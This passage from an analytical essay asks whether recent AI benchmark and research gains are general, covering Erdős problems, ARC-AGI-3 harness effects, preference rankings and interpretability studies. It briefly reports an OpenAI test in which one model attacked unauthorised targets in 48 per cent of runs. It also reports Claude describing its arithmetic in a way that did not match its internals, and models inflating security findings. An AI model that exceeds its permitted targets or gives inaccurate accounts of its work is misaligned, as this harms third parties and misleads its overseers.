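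2*m*(*n* − 1)! ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*!

Dividing both sides by 2(*n* − 1)! gives *m* ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*/2. A graph with more edges than that must therefore contain the tree, as Erdős and Sós conjectured.

Counting in two ways and building up step by step are standard techniques that mathematics students learn early on. The hard part was finding the right thing to count, which nobody had managed in more than sixty years. The three proofs of problem 126 also use elementary methods and are fairly short. Problem 571 may be different. Bloom considers its proof the most difficult of the five, and mathematicians will need some time to work out how much it relies on earlier research.

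In the unit distance problem, the model used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics. Quanta Magazine reports that nobody had successfully applied these ideas to the problem before. The tools were already known, but mathematicians admire one another for recognising that such tools might work in a distant area.

A gain can be general even if models only recombine known methods, because it only has to carry over to tasks the developer didn't prepare for. Human mathematicians also get most of their results by recombining what others have found. The Erdős results show that recombining known methods can go much further than it did with the small models in *OMEGA* and *RL Grokking Recipe*, but they don't show whether models can invent basic methods of their own.

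I think a stronger objection is that open problems pose new questions but are a familiar type of task. Developers train models heavily on mathematics, where software can grade millions of attempts. Erdős problems are mostly about number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which have proved easier for language models than other areas, and by 2026 companies were widely known to be competing to solve them. A model that solves an open problem in graph theory must be able to do something new there, but its improvement may still be confined to mathematics, or even to problems with short statements and checkable proofs.

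Preparation for one particular problem is easier to rule out. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes an open problem, from another of Epoch's collections, that Barreto and Price first solved with GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch then ran other models in its own harness, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each solved it at least some of the time. Three companies are unlikely to have each prepared for the same obscure question. The models could probably have solved it earlier if somebody had asked them in the right way.

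### What mathematicians have checked since

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October. That count includes Epoch AI's own five solutions and those by anyone else, with or without AI. Many came from a single OpenAI release. No model that Epoch AI had tested by then had a published training cutoff later than June 2026, so none of them should have learned these solutions in training. Future models may, and Epoch AI plans to leave out the solved problems when it compares those models.

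On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. That is roughly one group of results for every eleven problems. Earlier announcements didn't include the number of problems attempted. But OpenAI chose the problems itself, and a group may contain only partial progress or several results with a common idea, so this ratio isn't a success rate like the one for the Erdős benchmark.

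According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* adds that OpenAI revised 14 more, and that about 42 per cent of the main results had Lean versions. Readers have to rely on experts to check the other 58 per cent by hand. OpenAI withdrew only three of the 722 manuscripts, but nobody could have read all the others in one day.

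A correct proof doesn't show how a model arrived at it. OpenAI said that a single agent produced nearly every paper from a single prompt, but it did not publish the prompts or the computing time for each problem. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, would treat such claims as unverified until other people can use the model and repeat the results.

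People can also dispute how much of a result was new. After an earlier OpenAI announcement, in August, Scientific American reported criticism that the company had passed over two recent papers on one of the problems, a question in group theory. One critic, Francesco Fournier-Facio, argued that these papers showed humans were not stuck on the problem. He blamed the publicity, and thought OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to give proper credit in the paper itself. The model may have made a real advance, but it started much closer to the solution than the announcement suggested.

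The most famous result so far came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, and it consists of 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, several independent programs had checked the proof, and two tools had confirmed that it proves exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis.

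A few days after Alpöge's release, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* said that nobody outside his team had yet reported confirming that the code states the real problem. The certificate covers this point and describes how the community checked it, so it is the better evidence. The newspaper's caution still applies to a paper on the equations of fluid flow that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster posted the same day, because part of the data its proof depends on had not appeared.

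The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis could not have come from a stored answer, but it is weaker evidence of what a model can do by itself than the five Erdős solutions are. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps that he admits he has not yet mastered. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that his work with AI produced over 250,000 pages. Few people could have guided a model through that, and his account doesn't show how far Claude would have got with someone else or alone. A fairer test of the model's own ability would be to give it one $300 attempt, without a mathematician's help, at each of the 51 Erdős conjectures still open at the end of October.

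## Gains that come from the harness and the product

A model can get outside help from its harness, the software around it, as well as from a mathematician who steers it towards a proof. Some of the clearest measurements of how much a harness can add to a model's score come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games that ARC Prize released in March 2026 as the successor to its grid puzzles.

### Games without instructions

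In the games ARC Prize describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to work out both by trying things. Each game has several levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player learned earlier. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols so that general knowledge would be of little use.

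Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two of them completed. It published 25 games as a demonstration and keeps another 110 private. It uses half of the private games, the *semi-private* set, to test commercial models.

The score depends on how many actions a model needs as well as on how far it gets. If a typical successful person completes a level in *h* actions and the model takes *a*:

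level score = (*h* ÷ *a*)²

A cap limits the credit for beating people, and unfinished levels score zero. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last a weight of 5/15, which leads to scores like these:

| Levels completed | Actions compared with a person | Score for the game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | The same | 7% |
| 3 of 5 | Twice as many | 10% |
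| 5 of 5 | Twice as many | 25% |
| 3 of 5 | The same | 40% |
| 5 of 5 | The same | 100% |

A model that finishes every level but takes twice as many actions as a person scores lower than one that plays three levels efficiently and then gets stuck. The scoring penalizes wasted moves heavily, and a model that forgets what it has already tried will make a lot of them.

ARC Prize says humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, but that doesn't mean an ordinary person would score 100 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published game records that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

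### One model with two scores

The April 2026 revision of ARC Prize's paper lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the best model at release, with 0.50 per cent on the semi-private games. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent in July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra received two scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, because ARC Prize tested it in two harnesses.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. The *Standard* harness is the same for every developer's models. It carries a model's visible notes from one move to the next but not its hidden reasoning. The *Provider Adapter* harness uses memory features that the developer designed. For Astra, it keeps the hidden reasoning between moves and uses *compaction*, which replaces a long history with a summary. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six settings of reasoning effort, which control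 how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two well-known scores come from different effort settings. With effort held constant, the Provider Adapter added 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. It also made the model cheaper to run. The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for the one that scored 62.7 per cent.

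Oddly, Astra did better in the Standard harness with no hidden reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model without hidden reasoning thinks in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, it does some of its thinking in hidden reasoning, which the harness discards after every move. Chance may also explain part of the difference, since ARC Prize scores only a single run.

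OpenAI had complained about this in July. Its GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8 per cent on the semi-private games, and OpenAI's researchers looked at the attempts and saw that the model was working out each game from scratch on every turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI then ran the public games with retained reasoning and compaction, the settings it uses in its own products. Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

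ARC Prize and OpenAI agree on most of these facts but disagree about which score matters more. ARC Prize wants a minimal interface that treats all developers alike, and it thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI thinks a test should use a model as customers use it, and its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9 per cent score. ARC Prize now reports both scores. It calls Astra a step change in capability but says it isn't claiming the model is a general intelligence.

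Isolating the model's effect requires keeping the harness fixed. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Astra 62.7. Yet many reports compare Sol's 7.8 with the 99.9 per cent that Astra scored in a different harness. The Next Web points this out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* and admits that its own coverage made the same comparison. ARC Prize's *Results*, a summary table on its website, still lists 99.95 per cent for GPT-6 directly above older Standard scores, without labelling the harness.

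Even the Standard scores aren't perfectly comparable across 2026. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 1.5 per cent and linked to a new default prompt that explicitly invites the model to leave itself notes. Budgets may have differed too, since ARC Prize's testing policy limits a run to $10,000 but every Astra run cost at least $17,000. These changes are unlikely to explain a rise from 0.50 to 62.7 per cent, though they may have contributed to it.

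A fixed harness can also suit one model better than another. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, one point of dispute was whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older OpenAI interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had. If it had, part of Opus 5's lead over Sol came from the difference in interfaces.

### Whether memory counts as engineering or ability

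Context management is arguably engineering, because the network's parameters are identical in both harnesses and programmers wrote the software that stores the reasoning and decides when to summarise it. Since any programmer could already turn these settings on, Sol's improvement from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent is a usability gain.

On the other hand, the software stores the model's own reasoning and contains no information about the games. The people who set the human baseline could also remember their earlier thoughts. The Standard harness is more like having a new person take over after every move, with only the written notes to go on. It's useful to test whether a model can write good notes, but a model might do badly at that and still be good at learning unfamiliar games.

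So a better harness can't make the model more able, but it can make a test of the model's ability more accurate. The score with memory is the better estimate of how well Astra learns a new game. The difference between the two scores is not evidence of whether Astra is a better model than Sol.

A harness can also contain other people's solutions, and then the score measures their ability too. ARC Prize built one that gets 100 per cent on the public games by replaying human moves. In a less extreme case, it hired researchers to write harnesses while they could see only three of the public games. With one of these, the Duke harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of the game TR87. On another game, BP35, it scored 0.0 per cent with and without the harness. ARC Prize concludes that such harnesses don't carry over to unseen games. But TR87 was not one of the three games,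 according to the paper's list, so this harness seems to have carried over to some new games and not others.

The Decoder reports that Chollet objects to harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that are open to every customer, as long as testers report them and their cost. This is a sensible line, and it applies the distinction between general and case-specific gains to harnesses as well as to models. Anyone can check whether a harness is general by trying it on tasks its designers hadn't seen.

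General capability and case-by-case engineering are harder to tell apart when the model writes its own tools. In a third harness, called PRO-LONG, Astra could run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs to find paths, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. People supplied an environment for running the programs, but the model did the game-specific engineering.

Developers also move good ideas from the harness into the model. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which users got better answers by having a model reason step by step. OpenAI later trained its o1 model to do this unprompted. If the next generation of models learns to keep excellent notes, the Standard harness will no longer hold them back, and what counted as a usability gain in 2026 will look like an improvement in the model.

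### Old and new models in old and new harnesses

When a developer releases a new model together with a new harness, comparing the new product with the old one can't show how much each contributed. Testers need all four combinations. Here is an invented example:

| | Old harness | New harness | Gain from the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
| New model | 30% | 70% | 40 points |
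| Gain from the model | 10 points | 30 points | |

The whole improvement is 50 points, from 20 to 70 per cent. The new model adds 10 points in the old harness, and the new harness adds 20 points to the old model. That leaves 20 points, which appear only when someone uses both. Statisticians call this an *interaction*, and calculate it by adding the scores on one diagonal and subtracting those on the other:

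interaction = 70 + 20 − 30 − 40 = 20

In this example, the old model might keep notes but make little use of them, while the new model plans several moves ahead and needs somewhere to store its plans. The model's share of the 50 points then depends on the order of the changes. It is 10 points if the model changes first and 30 if the harness changes first. Averaging the two orders gives 20 points for the model and 30 for the harness, which is a fair way to divide the credit. But a company that has to keep its old harness can expect only the 10 points.

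Interactions are hard to measure because they combine the errors in all four scores. If each score has a standard error of 4 points, the model's gain in one harness has a standard error of 4 × √2, or about 6 points, and the interaction has a standard error of 8. An interaction of 20 points would be barely distinguishable from noise, and a smaller one could easily be due to chance.

The published results for Sol and Astra allow a rough version of this comparison:

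| | Reasoning discarded | Reasoning kept, with compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games, run by OpenAI) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (semi-private games, run by ARC Prize, maximum effort) | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Each row uses one set of games, so the harness gains of 25 and 36 points are fairly reliable. The model gains of 49 and 60 points compare scores on different games, but Sol scored 5.5 points higher on the public games than on the semi-private ones, which suggests that the difference in games changes these gains by only a few points. By the averaging method, about two thirds of the total rise comes from the model, so The Next Web's headline is too strong. The harness accounts for the step from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent, but most of Astra's lead over Sol remains when both have a memory.

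By November 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72, which are too close to the maximum to show which model learns games fastest. An older model can also reach the top with enough support. In *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, the software vendor Strands Agents claims 99.95 per cent for Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.16 per cent in the Standard harness. Outsiders don't have the private games, so the vendor presumably used the public ones, and developers can tune a harness to those without intending to cheat.

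Researchers can extend the method to more models and harnesses. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) tests GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on the public games, each at two levels of effort and in four versions of a coding agent. Designs like this can show which parts of a harness help, and whether they help a stronger model more or less than a weaker one.

The comparison still doesn't show whether the model's share is general or case-specific. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games. Anthropic hasn't explained the jump. On Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games, Opus 5 was statistically level with Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3, which is consistent with a narrower gain. Astra's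 improvement was also uneven. The Next Web reports that Astra matched its predecessor's score of 61 on an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, with large gains on some tasks and losses on others. A fairer test would repeat the four-way comparison on kinds of task that neither developer could have prepared for.

### Answers that people prefer

Developers can also build the help into the model with a little further training. The best-known case is InstructGPT. Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback, a 2022 paper by Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, describes it. Its predecessor, GPT-3, continued whatever text it was given. If someone asked it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might respond with a list of similar requests.

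OpenAI hired about 40 people to write good answers to thousands of prompts and to rank answers generated by a model. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the written answers, trained a second model to predict the rankings, and used its predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning. People preferred answers from a version of the resulting model, InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

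The smaller model surely contained less knowledge, but it had been trained to follow requests, and that mattered more to most customers. People preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 model the same size 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. Better prompting therefore closed 14 of the 35 points between InstructGPT's result and an even split, and that part is clearly a usability gain. More skilled prompting might have closed more, but the training may also have added some abilities that no prompt could. InstructGPT also did slightly worse than GPT-3 on several standard benchmarks until the researchers mixed ordinary pretraining text back into its training, so preference and test scores can move in opposite directions.

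If people's preferences decide a ranking, style can affect it even when the content is no better. Yann Dubois and colleagues showed this in 2024 with AlpacaEval, an automatic test in which a language model judges pairs of answers. They took one version of GPT-4 and changed only how much detail the prompt asked for. Against the model's ordinary answers, its brief answers had a win rate of 22.9 per cent and its wordy ones 64.3 per cent. After a statistical correction for length, the win rates ranged from 41.9 to 51.6 per cent.

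Human voters have similar tastes. On the website Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer. In August 2024 the site's researchers estimated how much length, headings, lists and bold type affected the votes, and found that length mattered most. When they corrected for style, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The correction isn't perfect, because longer answers are sometimes better.

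Very different models have also received nearly equal ratings on Arena. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news site's weekly summary of the rankings, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 1503 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 1502 in late November. On ARC-AGI-3 they scored 0.50 and 97.72 per cent respectively, though probably in different harnesses. The top model on Arena, at 1527, would beat either of them in only about 54 per cent of votes. Voters may be asking questions that all these models answer well.

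A model's personality can affect impressions in the same way. In 2025, one commentator said it is easy to make a model feel smarter by giving it a more appealing personality, and suspected that this explained much of the affection for an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A researcher who used models for mathematical work replied that personality couldn't explain his own experience. He said that until 2024 models had only produced fake proofs that wasted his time, but Claude 3.7 could answer questions about his notes, and Claude 4 could often write the next step or two of an argument correctly.

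The first commentator did not dispute this, since the remark was about first impressions. Returning to the same demanding task with each new model is a much better check than a first impression. But someone else asked whether the researcher had just become better at using the models, and he had in fact begun to keep fuller notes because they were now worth keeping. A user's habits are part of the harness, and they improve too. He could separate the effect of his notes from that of the new model by giving the new notes to the old model.

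### A security company that noticed little progress

In March 2025 the co-founder of a start-up complained publicly that recent progress in language models felt mostly fake. His company used them to search large programs for security flaws. Switching from GPT-4o to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 had improved the product a lot, but later versions of Claude had added little, and OpenAI's reasoning models nothing significant. The product had kept getting better, but he credited ordinary engineering. Founders in other industries had told him similar stories.

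He considered three explanations: developers might be training on the test questions, benchmarks might resemble exams too closely to predict useful work, or the models might be capable enough but tend to give answers that sound impressive. When he told the models to report only flaws that an attacker could exploit in a running product, they still reported harmless oddities as dangerous.

The replies raised several good objections. One cited a private test by the search company Kagi, on which GPT-4.5 had scored 69 per cent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 53 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 44. Those scores are evidence that cheating wasn't the whole explanation, though the test used the kind of short, tricky questions he thought unrepresentative. Someone from Google DeepMind said the company worked hard to keep test questions out of its training data, but acknowledged that developers do tune their models towards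 prominent benchmarks. Others asked whether the start-up's internal test could still show improvement, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already scored close to the maximum.

The most interesting objection was that the company had tuned its software to earlier models and then put new ones into it. Another security tester had also got little from OpenAI's reasoning models, but suspected that they needed different prompts, which his team hadn't yet worked out. In the invented table above, putting a new model into an old harness gives the 10-point gain. The founder's engineering had meanwhile produced the other kind of gain, from a better harness around much the same models. Nobody had measured what the newer models could do in software designed for them. The founder's complaint was good evidence that he couldn't get more value by swapping models, but weaker evidence that the models had stopped improving.

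Later models did make progress on this kind of work. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, which only approved security customers can use, found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox, a very large web browser program. A model can't have memorised flaws that nobody had reported, and searching for them is much closer to the founder's task than answering an exam question is. The result would be easier to judge if we knew the number of false alarms, the cost of the search and how the harness worked. GPT-6 Cyber is also a specialised model, so its success may owe a lot to targeted training.

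Security benchmark scores are a less certain guide. According to Willison, OpenAI reported 42.4 per cent for Astra on ExploitGym, compared with 30.3 for Sol. On ExploitBench, Astra scored 100 per cent, but sources disagree on Sol's score. Willison gives it as 78.5 per cent, while The Next Web says OpenAI's announcement first gave 5.5 and then 11.5 per cent, the second at a reasoning setting customers can't buy. Astra's lead could therefore be as small as 21.5 points or as large as 94.5.

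Some evidence also suggests that models have become better at staying within the limits of a task, which was part of the founder's complaint. OpenAI tested whether a model given a difficult or impossible security task would attack targets it had no permission to attack. Without the finished product's safeguards, Sol did so 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. This is OpenAI's own test, and attacking the wrong target is a different fault from padding a report with harmless findings. A start-up could measure padding by giving old and new models the same code and instructions, then counting how many of the reported flaws an engineer can exploit.

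## Evidence from inside the model

Comparing an old and a new model on the same task shows how much the results changed, but not what changed inside the model. The developer may have improved a procedure the model uses for many tasks, or added many rules that each work for only one. Researchers who can examine a model's internals can look for this difference directly. They can also distinguish between systems that would give identical answers, such as Block's lookup table and a thinking person.

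A language model turns each fragment of text into a long list of numbers, then adjusts the lists through dozens of layers. *Attention heads* copy information from one place in the text to another, and *neurons* respond to patterns in a single fragment's list. *Activations* are the values these parts take for a particular text. A *feature* is a pattern of activations that stands for something recognisable, such as Texas or a rhyme. A *circuit* is a set of parts that together carry out a task.

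Finding a feature doesn't prove that the model uses it, so researchers also *intervene* by changing some activations and checking whether the answer changes as they predicted. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. To complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then answered Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered Sacramento. The model was therefore working in two steps, though the researchers also found a shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin.

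### Arithmetic from many small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four models answer problems such as "226 − 68 =" without writing out intermediate steps. To find which parts of a model were involved, they ran it on a second problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and saved its activations. They then inserted these into the first calculation, one part at a time. If an insertion pushed the answer from 158 towards 38, they took that part to be involved in the calculation.

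In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers to the end of an arithmetic problem, and neurons in the second half of the network produce the answer. Researchers kept this circuit and replaced all other activity with its average. The circuit alone accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance, with only about 200 neurons in each of the later layers.

Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and makes every answer in that range more likely. Several such rules can single out one number. In an invented example, the range leaves 31 candidates for 226 − 68, and a rule for even results leaves 16. A rule for results ending in 8 leaves 158, 168 and 178, and a rule for results with a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 leaves only 158. In the real model, the rules add to candidates' scores instead of eliminating candidates,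 and the model gives the answer with the highest score.

Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to rules of this sort. When they switched off all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95 per cent. Accuracy on other problems fell less. They also examined versions of another model, Pythia, saved at different stages of training. At every stage, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, so the rules had not replaced some earlier method.

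This ability is general, but only within a narrow range. About 500,000 additions of whole numbers have a result of 1,000 or less, and the researchers examined 3,200 neurons for each operation, so each rule must cover many problems, unlike an entry in a lookup table. But a rule about results between 150 and 180 is useless for ten-digit numbers, while the method children learn at school works for numbers of any length.

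The researchers defined the types of rule by eye and counted a neuron as a match if the overlap passed 60 per cent, so the rules are approximate descriptions. Llama 3 also reads each number up to 1,000 as a single fragment, which makes it hard for the model to add digit by digit. Nikankin and colleagues accept that a model that reads digits separately might work differently. A model that writes out its working might also work differently, because it can apply a small rule repeatedly.

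### Orbits without Newton's law

Arithmetic rules that stop at 1,000 are easy to catch with a larger number. A model can also predict almost perfectly while lacking the law behind its data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network with 109 million parameters on ten million sequences of planets' positions, each from a different simulated solar system. Its predictions for new solar systems explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position. The simulated planets obeyed Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

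*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ ÷ *r*²

To test whether the network had learned this law, the researchers trained it further on examples of the force and looked at how it generalised to other cases. Strictly, this tests behaviour rather than activations. They preferred it because a network can contain information it doesn't use.

The researchers then had a program search for a formula that fitted the network's answers in five samples of solar systems. It found a different wrong formula for each sample, and three of the five left out distance altogether. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)). The same search recovered Newton's law in all five samples when applied to the answers of a simple prediction method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, so the examples contained enough information to find the law.

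Models trained on moves in the board game Othello had a similar weakness. Their preferred next moves were almost always legal, but when the researchers trained them to reconstruct the board, they often produced a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the real one. They had apparently learned little beyond what they needed to predict moves.

Even an incomplete model of the board produced a large gain on a task outside the original training. Vafa and colleagues report in an appendix that a network of the kind used in language models, after training on Othello moves, learned to tell which player had more pieces with 95.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 75.4 per cent without that training.

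In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure with orbits to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own random starting values, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, and it could hardly calculate gravity without accurate distances.

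In their own, simpler simulations, Liu and colleagues supplied coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training. They then tested how well they could read certain quantities from the activations, where 1 is a perfect score:

| Past positions the network could use | Force on the planet | Shape of its ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network represented the shape of the orbit when it was given a long history of positions, much as Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses. When it was given only two positions, it represented the force instead, as Newton did. Its predictions were better with the long history.

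These results weaken the case for many special rules. An ellipse is one compact description that covers every orbit in the simulations, but it would fail if a passing star disturbed the planet, whereas Newton's law of gravitation would still apply. Vafa and colleagues' network may have learned neither the ellipse nor the law.

The success with two positions owes a lot to the experimenters, however. For short time steps, the next position follows approximately from this formula:

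next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

To predict the next position accurately from the two it has, the network must compute something equivalent to the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. The researchers knew this when they restricted the history. In Chollet's terms, they supplied some of the solution as prior knowledge.

### One rule in many settings

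Small rules can also serve tasks that look unrelated. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path through the network estimates the sum at about 92. Another uses the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model output a description of the school method of carrying the one, which doesn't match the process the researchers saw inside it.

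Lindsey and colleagues found the feature for 6 plus 9 active in very different texts. These included a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict when an observation would end, a table of business costs, and a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives the year of publication, 1995. When they replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998.

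Claude 3.5 Haiku also uses many small rules for arithmetic, but at least one of them serves many kinds of text. That counts against the strongest version of Lunt's suggestion that a model learns the same rule separately in each field. The model can also use addition as an intermediate step. For (4 + 5) × 3, features for 4 plus 5 push towards the answer 9, while others detect the remaining multiplication and use the 9 to reach 27.

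Some features are shared between languages too. The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features in the parts they had identified as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. They then replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, and the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each question. But they had to apply the new features at six times their normal strength, so the experiment was far from the model's ordinary operation.

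To check this on more than one question, they translated paragraphs on many topics and measured what share of the features active in either version were active in both. In the middle layers, translations shared many more features than unrelated paragraphs did. The overlap was greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different alphabets. If the overlap keeps growing with scale, larger models will be better at using what they learn in one language in another. But two models are too few to establish a trend. Translation also leaves a paragraph's meaning unchanged, so it is an easier test of sharing than moving from tax law to chemistry.

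Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their examples from the successes. They trace the steps in a substitute model that only partly reproduces the original and doesn't explain how attention heads decide what to copy. Their interventions on the real model make individual findings more credible but don't show how common shared features are. Outsiders can't repeat the work on Claude because Anthropic doesn't publish the model's parameters.

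Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic have since argued more broadly, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), that models have something like the brain's *global workspace*. According to global workspace theory, a small part of the brain's activity is available for speech, deliberate reasoning and other flexible uses, while most processing stays automatic. As MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains, the researchers estimated each activation's average effect, across many contexts, on what the model will eventually write. This picks out concepts that the model is ready to put into words.

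If different tasks use the same workspace, a model could use a result from one process in another, which would help explain how skills combine. But averaging over many contexts may favour concepts with broad effects and miss those that matter in only one kind of task. A shared workspace could also be where hundreds of specialised processes exchange information, which is roughly how the theory describes the brain.

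The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, place the workspace in a band of intermediate layers. Their commentary is expert but not fully independent, since they discussed the research with one of its authors while it was under way, and the research changed partly in response to their questions.

### What reasoning training changes

Comparing a model before and after training is a more direct way to find the cause of a gain. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) examined nine pairs of models, each a base model and a reasoning model made from it. They sorted the sentences in each reasoning model's working into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result or setting a smaller goal. For each kind, they looked for an adjustment to the base model's activations that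 would make it produce that kind of step.

They then built a hybrid. The base model wrote the solution, but whenever the reasoning model would have chosen a different next fragment of text, the reasoning model's activations determined which adjustment to apply. The hybrid's success is the share of the reasoning model's improvement that it recovers:

share recovered = (hybrid − base model) ÷ (reasoning model − base model)

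The average share over three maths benchmarks was about 76 per cent for the four models trained by reinforcement learning alone, although the researchers adjusted only 5 to 12 per cent of the text fragments. It was 11 per cent for five more models, four trained to imitate a stronger model and one trained by both methods. In control tests on two of the reinforcement learning models, applying a randomly chosen kind of step reduced the share from about 77 per cent to between 20 and 28 per cent. Random adjustments made the hybrid worse than the base model.

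Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already take, while imitation adds new ones. This agrees with the finding that many base models catch up with their trained versions when they get enough attempts. But the average hides a difference between small and large models. These are the scores, in per cent, on the competition problems of MATH-500:

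| Parameters | Base model | Hybrid | After reinforcement learning | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 27.3 | 36.2 | 36.6 | 95% |
| 1.5 billion | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 83% |
| 7 billion | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 50% |
| 32 billion | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |

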